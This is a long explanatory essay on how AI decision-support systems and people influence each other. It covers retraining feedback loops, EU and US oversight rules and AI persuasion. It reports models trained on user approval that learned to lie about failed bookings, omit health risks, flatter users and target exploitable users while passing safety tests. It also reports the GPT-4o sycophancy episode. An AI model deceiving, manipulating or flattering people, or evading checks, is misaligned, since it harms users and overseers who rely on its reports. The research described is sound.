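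Retraining can settle on a stable model that is not a good one. Lee and Zrnic also analyse a method meant to find the optimal model. It gives slightly different versions to two halves of the population, compares the errors and moves towards the better version. This measures the model's influence directly, but the guarantees weaken as the number of adjustable parameters grows, and they depend on assumptions about the shape of the error function. A hospital also might not want to vary its advice just to learn from the results.

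Generative models, which produce text or images, have a similar problem. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites research on model collapse, in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lose variety or degenerate in other ways. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) finds that models can avoid collapse if every round of training includes real data. Its theory leaves out how people select and edit generated text before publishing it, which could make the problem better or worse. Doctors do this kind of editing when they correct notes drafted by an AI.

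An easier option is to give less weight to passive acceptance, such as a click on "accept" one second after the recommendation appears. A doctor who gave the same answer before seeing the recommendation provides much better evidence than one who only clicked. Suhr and colleagues recommend that companies at least restrict training to decisions that are probably correct, though they didn't test this.

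Disagreement can then dominate the data. Suppose the software recommends a drug for 100 similar patients, and doctors accept 90 times and override ten times. If each acceptance counts for a tenth of an override, the data contain the equivalent of nine votes for the drug and ten against it, and the next model will stop recommending it. Cases without advice could help the developers choose a better weight. If doctors prescribe the drug to 60% of such patients without a recommendation, each acceptance should count for one-sixth of an override, which gives 15 votes for the drug and ten against. But this weight reproduces what doctors would have done alone, so it also discards any improvement from the advice.

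None of these methods can establish whether decisions are getting better. To find out, the hospital needs to check some decisions against ground truth, by asking outside experts to review the cases or by following up the patients, as Suhr and colleagues also recommend. With a random sample of 400 decisions, the hospital could measure an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to notice the fall to 86% in the opening example. With a sample of 100, the margin would be about 6 points, and the hospital could easily miss the fall. Each check takes an expert's time, and where experts disagree, the hospital may need several experts for each case.

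Using only cases whose outcomes are already in the records saves money, but these cases are not typical, because doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) calls such outcomes selective labels and notes that medical statisticians have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. A model may also do better on the kinds of patients whose results are usually available, because it saw more of them in training. Testing it on those patients would then overstate its accuracy for everyone else.

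The software can even cause the missing outcomes. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers a tool that tells doctors when a laboratory test has a highly predictable result, so they can skip it. If they follow the advice, there is no result to compare with the prediction. To check whether the tool was still right, the hospital would have to keep running a random sample of the tests the tool recommends skipping.

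## Whose goals the influence serves

Checking decisions against ground truth takes experts' time, while recording a click on "accept" or a thumbs-up takes almost no effort, so companies are tempted to judge their systems by approval or compliance. Suppose doctors accept 60 of a system's 100 recommendations. Better advice could raise that number to 80, but so could making doctors want what the system recommends, hiding facts that would make them object, or making rejection so tedious that they stop reporting their doubts. The score would be the same in each case, so a system trained to raise it may learn any of these methods, even if nobody intended that.

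### Systems that change what people want

Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a system can change them. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about health, which satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she approves of the result, though she might have been horrified by it when she made the request.

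To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, *θ*, to a Markov decision process. It covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action depends on *θ*, and actions can change *θ*. They argue that a recommender trained on clicks over many visits in effect maximises

Σ *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*; *θₜ*)

where *sₜ* is the situation at step *t*, *aₜ* is what the system does, and *θₜ* is the person's state of mind at that moment.

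In another example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him love them. The system loses 100 points for the first one it recommends, because he still dislikes them, and gains 100 for each later one. The total becomes positive only at the third step, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead gets the highest score by converting him.

Planning fewer steps ahead removes that incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less later, and a system that plans only one step ahead doesn't count that loss. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is safe in general.

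They also point out that the influence can seem desirable when the same numbers describe a different situation. Bob's rewards could describe a child who hates piano practice until she gets good at it. Designers therefore have to decide which version of a person should judge the system, and the paper finds a flaw in each of eight possible answers.

| Whose judgement the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
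|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to convert Bob |
| The person's at the end | Early objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| The person's at the start | She may be held to views she would have outgrown |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help her improve on that path, and may still influence her badly |
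| The person's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how her preferences develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Clickbait pays |
| That of one "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
| Every version of her, none of which may do worse than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Judging a system's influence by a person's initial wishes can lead the system to change that person, even though this standard looks like the safest. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial wish pushes him into that life and keeps him in it.

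The last rule in the table seems most usable where a person's earlier and later views rarely differ, as with a warning about a dangerous dose. It is little help to an assistant that talks to people about their diet, politics or careers.

### Language models trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval produces this behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with prior safety training, and mostly used the same model to play the users. In each round, they collected conversations, labelled those with especially good or bad ratings as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and retrained the model on the labels. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

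In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they tried and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use or violence.

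The researchers then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details about them and treated everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and excessive agreement were the same as before training. Reading a sample of conversations might also miss the problem, because 50 conversations chosen at random would have a 36% chance of including none with these users.

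Two remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking, which the second model often failed to detect.

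Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the smoking setting unrealistic. Their experiments are good evidence that training can find and exploit weaknesses in feedback, but they don't show how common such weaknesses are among real users.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on 25 April. By 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and the next day they began restoring the old version.

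The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, though each had looked beneficial alone. Before the release, standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for excessive agreement and went ahead because users had responded well. OpenAI's account contains no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the ratings contributed.

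In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should penalise flattery that people later regret. But according to Carroll and colleagues' analysis, it could also reward slower kinds of influence, because a system judged over months has more time to benefit from changing its users.

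Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy, and they disagree about how much of it comes from training on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation in two stages. First, the reward model learns from people who prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Then training favours the answers the reward model scores highly. Suppose 20% of a model's answers endorse a user's false belief, but 40% of the highest-scoring answers do. Training on those answers will push the share up towards 40%. If raters rewarded accuracy enough to lower the share among the highest-scoring answers to 10%, the same training would make sycophancy rarer.

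*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that mixed findings on this question come partly from how researchers measure sycophancy. They often count how many answers a model changes when a user objects. A high count may mean that objections have a strong effect, or that the model only slightly favoured its first answers. According to the paper, the later stages of training mostly change how strongly the model favours its first answers. It also cites a study in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases.

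*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses separate tests for three kinds of sycophancy: changing a factual answer after an objection, siding with a user's stated beliefs, and protecting a user's self-image. A model could pass one test and fail another, so papers that report different amounts of sycophancy don't necessarily contradict each other.

Sycophancy complicates the advice to record a doctor's judgement before she sees the software's. If the software can read her diagnosis, it may agree, and she may take the agreement as independent confirmation. The software should produce its own answer before it receives hers.

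### How well AI can persuade

Approval-seeking systems would matter less if people were hard to influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

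The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Then 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

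The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and groups of persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was wrong, since how strongly they suspected it of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

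Giving people facts counts as rational argument, which Pedrazzoli and colleagues place far from manipulation on their scale, only if people weigh the facts carefully enough. If false facts work as well as true ones, people aren't doing that. A doctor who reads a long list of reasons for a recommendation could also fail to weigh them carefully, although she knows more about medicine than most participants knew about policy. The AI's advantage was smaller with better-informed people, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for less-informed ones.

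The AI also changed what people did. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. One conversation therefore does little lasting harm or good, but people consult decision-support software every day. The participants were also paid to take part. The researchers had told the AI to persuade them, so the study measures what AI can do when given that goal, not how often it persuades people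 unprompted.

### The dispute over manipulation

Defenders of nudging hold that no arrangement of choices is neutral. They can add that personalized nudges could avoid some of the harm that uniform ones do. In a case Sunstein described in 2016, households received green electricity by default when they moved into a new home. Those who kept it were poorer on average than those who switched to a cheaper, dirtier supplier, so poorer people paid more for a public benefit. Software with data on each household's circumstances could make green electricity the default only for those who could easily afford it.

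Critics answer that the same knowledge makes a nudge harder to notice and resist. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for nudges that use large amounts of data to tailor the choices a person sees and keep adjusting them as she responds. Everyone in a cafeteria can see where the fruit is, but nobody else sees the arrangement on a person's own screen, so people can't easily compare notes and discover that the software is steering them.

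An experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues (2020) shows how such steering can work. In each of 100 rounds, participants chose between the same two options. Each option paid out in exactly 25 rounds, but an AI system decided which ones. If the rewards were placed at random, people would choose each option about half the time. The system had learned to time the rewards so that people chose its target option 70% of the time. It adapted to each player, treating people who kept switching differently from those who stuck with the first option that paid.

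The system did not need a theory of psychology to do this, so its developers may not know which human weakness it exploits. That makes side effects hard to predict or fix. Defaults are a simple example of why it matters to know the reason a nudge works. Better information might help poorer households that keep a default green electricity tariff because they take it as official advice, but it probably won't help if they keep it because they have no time to compare suppliers.

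A further objection is that a system's aims can be unclear even to the company that sets them. A company might train its system to keep customers, assuming that good advice will do so, but when advisers compete, worse advice can win customers. Suppose two betting advisers both know that the favourite in each football match has a 70% chance of winning. If the newcomer gives the same tips as the established adviser, clients have no reason to switch. If the newcomer always backs the underdog, it is right in 30% of matches, and in each of those its rival is wrong. Kurvers and colleagues (2021) found that dishonest advisers consistently won more clients than honest ones in games like this, apparently because people judge advice too much by the outcome of a single event.

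Defenders of nudging are right that no screen is neutral, but that doesn't tell us whether a list of drugs should start with the best one for the patient or the most profitable one. The critics' objections are strongest when the system's owner gains from users' mistakes, and weaker when users have chosen the goal themselves and can see whether the software is helping them reach it.

### Disclosure, consent and self-nudging

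Disclosure is the simplest remedy. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Hertwig and Ryall, 2019) notes that some nudges may work only because people can't detect them or see how they operate. Defenders of nudging have proposed a publicity test, under which governments would use only nudges they were willing to defend in public. This should discourage the most embarrassing nudges, and it lets outsiders object.

Disclosure does less to protect the user. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reviews evidence in which telling people about a nudge did not change its effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that doctors who know about a default will resist it when it is wrong.

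Consent is more demanding, because the person has to agree to the influence and be able to withdraw. Thaler and Sunstein rely on a right to opt out as a safeguard against misguided or self-interested planners. But influence can change what someone agrees to. Alice consented when she asked her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, and later withdrew that consent. If the assistant had spent the months in between soothing her worries, her withdrawal would be poor evidence that she was better off. Regularly asking for consent again doesn't fully solve this, because Bob would renew his consent to conspiracy theories once he had come to love them.

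Self-nudging means arranging one's own choices, for example by keeping biscuits out of sight. Software could let a doctor choose to be interrupted only about dangerous drug interactions, or to have its diagnosis hidden until she has written hers. Callaway and colleagues' method would allow this if users chose the objective. This answers much of the critics' case, because the person sets the aim and knows that the nudge exists.

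Self-nudging still depends on the options the company offers and on what people ask for. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities and new ways to adjust ChatGPT's behaviour. A user could ask for blunt criticism or for constant praise. Someone who would misuse a flattering assistant may be the most likely to choose one, so a company would need to limit what users can select.

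### Why a nudger may avoid boosting

A boost avoids many of these problems by improving the person's own judgement, so she needs less steering afterwards. Hertwig and Ryall ask whether a policymaker who could provide a boost would choose to. In their model, a boost is free, works immediately and removes a bias permanently. Nudges use the bias and leave it in place.

In one of their examples, a diner picks the right meal only 60% of the time because she relies too much on the cafeteria's layout to judge what she needs. A layout that always favours the low-calorie meal raises this to 80%, and so does a boost. The same layout lowers another diner's rate from 90% to 80%, but a policymaker under pressure from spinach growers might use it anyway.

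The main result concerns repeated decisions. Suppose a hospital and its doctors want the same thing in 90% of decisions, but the hospital prefers a cheaper test in the other 10%. The hospital scores +1 when a doctor does what it wants and −1 when she doesn't. If nudges always work, its average score is 1. If it boosts the doctors, they choose well by their own standards, and its average score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Boosting works as well as nudging when the two sides agree, but it ends the hospital's influence when they disagree. The hospital therefore never boosts, even though boosting is free and conflicts are rare.

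This changes if nudges fail in the decisions where both sides agree and the doctors get those decisions wrong on their own. The hospital can then correct those decisions only with a boost. If the stakes are equal and conflicts are no more common than agreements, it will boost. If conflicts are more common, it will boost only if it cares little enough about the future. Hertwig and Ryall suggest, very loosely, that politicians who fear losing office soon are more likely to boost because they have less future influence to protect.

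The assumption that boosts are free makes the argument stronger, since any real cost would make them less attractive. The model leaves out some reasons to boost. A hospital might value doctors who can work when the software fails, and a professional body might require training. But a company that sells decision support and earns money when users follow its advice has much the same incentive as the policymaker, so such companies probably shouldn't be the only suppliers of boosts.

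### When different aims still help

A recommender can be useful without sharing a person's preferences. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that narrow a long list of options to a shortlist from which the person picks. Its model assumes that people sometimes misjudge which option they would like best.

Suppose Alice can take route 1, 2 or 3, and route 1 is best for her. She never mistakes route 3 for the best, but 10% of the time she wrongly prefers route 2 to route 1. A map application that shares her preferences and suggests two routes would show 1 and 2, leaving her with the same 10% chance of error as when she chooses alone. An application with different preferences might wrongly rank route 3 above route 2 and show 1 and 3. She would then choose correctly every time, because route 2, the one she confuses with route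 1, is not shown.

The benefit disappears if the application often leaves out her best route. If it omits that route on 5% of trips and otherwise shows routes 1 and 3, she gets the best route 95% of the time, which is still better than choosing alone. If it omits the route on more than 10% of trips, she would do better alone. A recommender with different aims therefore helps when it usually includes what the person wants and excludes the options she tends to choose by mistake.

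A single system usually serves many people, and some can lose even when the average user gains. If 90 users each gain 2 points and ten each lose 5, the average gain is 1.3, but those ten would be better off without the system. Song and colleagues use the term "uplift" for a system that leaves every type of user better off than they would be deciding alone. They prove that the highest average always comes from a system with no randomness in its recommendations. But uplift sometimes requires randomness, perhaps because a fixed short list can permanently exclude what a minority wants.

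The analysis is theoretical and assumes that Alice's preferences stay the same and that the application only selects options, without describing route 3 misleadingly or making the other routes hard to find. A film service with unusual selection criteria fits these conditions reasonably well, but one that trains its users to enjoy whatever is cheapest to supply does not, because it changes the preferences they would use to judge it.

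### People who steer the system

Users can try to steer a system, but the controls they get may be weak. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation reported that YouTube's controls for rejecting videos, such as "dislike" and "not interested", did little to prevent similar recommendations. One possible reason is that a recommender combines these clicks with the person's other activity on the site. If it gave a view and a rejection equal weight, someone who had watched 50 videos on a subject and rejected one would still appear to like the subject. YouTube may have changed its controls since 2022, so the finding is weak evidence about how they work today.

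Controls that have little effect can be worse than none. In Gomez and colleagues' bird experiment, people accepted more advice after giving input that didn't change the advice. A company could test whether its controls work by applying them for a random half of the people who click them, then comparing what the two groups see.

Other people steer AI systems for their own gain. Williams and colleagues warn that users could deliberately reward harmful answers to teach a model bad behaviour. Sellers have a more ordinary reason to steer AI agents, which now choose products for shoppers. Some of these agents are easy to steer. Cherep and colleagues found that four models accepted the default option every time.

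In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) looked for signs of this on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers that gets much of its referral traffic from ChatGPT. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how options are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice noticeably worse for people. For example, adding "high customer satisfaction" to a listing may have little effect on a shopper who can read the reviews but a strong effect on an agent.

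The researchers analysed more than six million product listings from before and after ChatGPT's release. GPT-5-mini, acting as the shopping agent, decided whether to select each product. The researchers then trained other models to predict these decisions, with and without the text of the listing. They measured how much usable information the text contains about the agent's choice by how much it improved the predictions, in bits.

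Suppose a model gives the agent's actual decision a probability of 50% without the listing's text and 80% with it. The text then contains about 0.68 bits of usable information. On Etsy, the average rose by 0.143 bits after ChatGPT's release, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. A rise of that size would take the 80% in the example to about 88%. A study with human participants found little or no change in how informative the listings were for people.

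More information in a listing doesn't necessarily increase sales, because a clearer listing can also make an agent's rejection more predictable. Frey and Ethayarajh found that such listings had more reviews, a rough measure of sales, but only after ChatGPT's release. They found no increase in categories such as art, where buyers tend to dislike the use of AI.

The data are observational, so they can't establish why sellers changed their wording. Some may have written for AI agents on purpose, while others may have copied successful shops. The researchers report that the spread of AI-assisted writing doesn't explain the increase. The seller's intention makes little difference to the shopper, who sees the product the agent picked and probably couldn't tell from reading the listing which words had influenced the choice.

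## Rules and working arrangements for influence in both directions

A hospital that installs decision-support software may face separate rules on how the software influences its doctors, how far they can overrule it and how it learns from them. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, mainly in its 2024 AI Act. The Act calls a company that develops a system and puts it on the market a provider, and an organisation that uses the system a deployer. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices.

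| What the rule covers | Rule | Whom it binds | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on people | AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Power to disagree | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers (14) and deployers (26) of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Learning from people | AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | As for Articles 14 and 26 |
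| Fully automated decisions | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that use personal data | May 2018 |
| App-based work | Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Clinical software in the US | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, not binding | Software makers | Revised January 2026 |
| Planned changes to medical AI in the US | FDA guidance, not binding | Device makers | Reissued August 2025 |

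The high-risk rules were due in August 2026 and August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on the market before the new dates is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company may therefore have a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even when users' overrides show that it needs a redesign.

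### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) bans some kinds of manipulation by AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if four conditions hold at once:

- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
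- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

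Most of the nudges in clinical software would probably be legal. In the kidney trial, the ticked boxes were visible and doctors could untick them. A few doctors seem to have signed orders by mistake, but that falls far short of purposeful manipulation. The language model that Williams and colleagues trained to leave out the risks of smoking is more likely to be illegal, because it could seriously harm real users. Their model that lied about booking a ticket was certainly deceptive, but a missed trip may not count as significant harm. Consumer law could still apply, since the Act leaves it in force.

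The guidelines also list misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people miss the rest. If the other conditions hold, this could cover software that highlights some facts in a patient's file to keep a doctor from noticing others.

The guidelines cover manipulation that nobody intended. Their example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings during training on human feedback, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues analysed. But the guidelines exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures. It is unclear whether this exclusion would apply to a system trained on approval. A provider could run the standard safety tests, find nothing and claim to have done enough, although such tests missed the problem in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

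Disclosure isn't always a defence either, because the ban can cover influence that people notice but can't resist. This fits the evidence that telling people about a nudge often doesn't weaken it. According to the guidelines, though, visible labels on chatbots and deep fakes are expected to reduce deception.

The ban excludes lawful persuasion and minor effects on behaviour, and the European Commission wants authorities to interpret it narrowly. They would struggle to apply it to a default that costs each customer a few euros a year, even if the seller chose that default purely for profit.

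### The authority to disagree

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the current duty to design high-risk systems for human oversight. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the output and to stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of it, particularly when the system makes recommendations to people.

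When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers. A deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. For Annex III systems, the deployer must also inform the people the decisions concern.

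These articles regulate what overseers can do but set no minimum for what they achieve. A bank could give its loan officers a course on automation bias and an override button, and the officers might still approve nearly every wrong recommendation. Neither article requires the bank to log overrides as such, or the provider to learn from them. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides anyway, and to use patterns of disagreement when they update the model.

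Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

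A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan. The court didn't specify what percentage of scores a lender must follow to meet this test, and a high percentage alone can't show whether loan officers have stopped checking the scores.

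The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, goes further than the AI Act in its rules for human overseers. They must have the authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for using it. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can also ask for an explanation and a review of certain decisions, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks.

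EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A Greek bill with similar rules on oversight, explanation and review is open for public consultation until 19 November, according to the business site ot.gr. If the government is relying on this bill to implement the directive, it will then have 13 days to pass it.

Under a 2016 US law, decision-support software for health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on it. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA was wary of software that gives a single recommendation, partly because of automation bias. Its revised guidance of January 2026 is more lenient when only one option is clinically appropriate. Like Article 14, the American condition concerns whether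 a doctor can check the advice, and a tired doctor may still not read even a clear explanation.

### Learning after release

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the AI Act's rule on feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its future inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

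The provision may not cover a company that trains a new version each year on its users' decisions but keeps each version fixed while people use it. The old version's advice would still contaminate the new training data, but the company could argue that no single version "continues to learn". The provision also addresses biased outputs, but when doctors follow a model's mistakes, they can make the next model less accurate without making it biased against any group.

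Measurement is another difficulty. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 doesn't require them to state how accurate people are when they use it. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and practical difficulties in applying it to machine learning.

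Article 15 also requires protection against people who tamper with training data. That duty covers tampering by "unauthorised third parties", so it may not cover a user who deliberately gives misleading ratings through the normal feedback button. The general duty to make systems resilient to errors might apply instead.

The FDA has a more specific arrangement for changing a model. A company applying to sell a medical device that uses AI can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For instance, a company might plan to retrain its model on data from more hospitals and release the new version only if it misses no more cases than the old one on a fixed set of test patients.

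The AI Act has a similar rule. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new assessment. Both arrangements make the company commit to a test before it knows how the new model will score, which makes it harder to pick a test that favors the model later. But the test still needs answers that the old model's advice hasn't influenced.

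### The dispute over human oversight

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Chen, published an influential criticism of oversight rules in 2022. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms, because having a human reviewer makes an algorithm look safe enough to adopt. He proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and then to submit both to public review.

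European officials have raised some of the same doubts. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch from the European Data Protection Supervisor, rejects several assumptions, including that overseers have the authority to decide, that people and machines work better together, and that explanations improve oversight. It defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that definition, a hospital that has never measured what its reviewers catch doesn't know whether its oversight is effective.

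Oversight can also shift blame onto the person doing the overseeing. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technological system's reputation. Suppose a loan officer has one minute per application and approves a bad recommendation. Her name is on the decision, but other people chose the model, designed the screen and set the pace. *Pracownik musi kontrolować AI. Sam przycisk „zatwierdź” może nie wystarczyć*, on the Polish legal site Infor.pl, similarly argues that oversight loses its meaning when a company holds an employee responsible but gives her no real right to object.

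A fairer record would show what the officer saw, which version of the model produced it and how many cases she had to handle that hour. It would let an investigator see whether a careful officer could have done better, without excusing carelessness.

The case for keeping oversight is partly moral. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* argues that European lawmakers gave humans primacy out of respect for human autonomy, despite doubts about whether people can oversee machines that exceed their abilities. Many people would rather have a human decide whether to take away their benefits, even if the human is no more accurate. But Article 14 also gives oversight the practical aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a reviewer who never catches anything doesn't serve that aim.

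Letting people override a machine also has a practical benefit, because they can catch its mistakes, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County and the loan officers in Wang, Zhang and Lu's experiment did. The fault in Allegheny County affected the live database queries, so testing the model before release might not have revealed it. Without the power to override, the workers and loan officers could not have made these corrections, and designers would not have had the information the corrections provide.

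Green's criticism is strongest when an institution uses oversight to justify a system it would otherwise reject, and much weaker when the system has already passed a proper test and the override is an extra protection. His demand for evidence is reasonable in both cases, because the quality of overrides can differ as much as it did between the hotline workers and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied.

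### Challenging a score at work

Workers can be affected by a system's advice without seeing it. An article in Social Europe reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers in British call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% had their voices constantly recorded. This recording typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software rates the emotional tone of a conversation. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of each agent's calls, but the software can score all of them. An agent's average should therefore depend less on which calls a supervisor happens to hear, provided the scores measure the right thing.

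The researchers also interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. According to these interviews, sentiment scores could affect up to 40% of a worker's variable pay, and some workers' scores had dropped without explanation. Managers and software suppliers typically said the software analysed only the technical content of calls, but many representatives suspected that it also reacted to tone or accent and might disadvantage neurodiverse staff. Many managers had only a limited understanding of how it worked.

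In some of the call centres, an employee can easily ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while in others a review is hard to get. Workers seemed less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct the scores. The article gives no figures for this finding, which appears to rest on the interviews. Employers that allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain the difference. The finding is about how workers feel about the software, so reviews could be popular without making the scores more accurate.

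Britain has no law specifically on AI. From December 2027, the EU's rules on oversight will apply to AI that manages workers. The EU's AI Act already bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical and safety reasons, so software that scored an agent's tone of voice might be illegal there. That would depend on what the software measures, which the British workers couldn't find out.

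The article also found that employers often consulted workers only after deciding to adopt the software. By then, employers may already have decided how scores affect pay. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system, but being informed does not give workers a say in whether the employer buys it.

### A working procedure

An organisation can turn these rules and findings into a routine. The table shows how well the evidence supports each step. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, but not the whole routine.

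| Step | Support |
|---|---|
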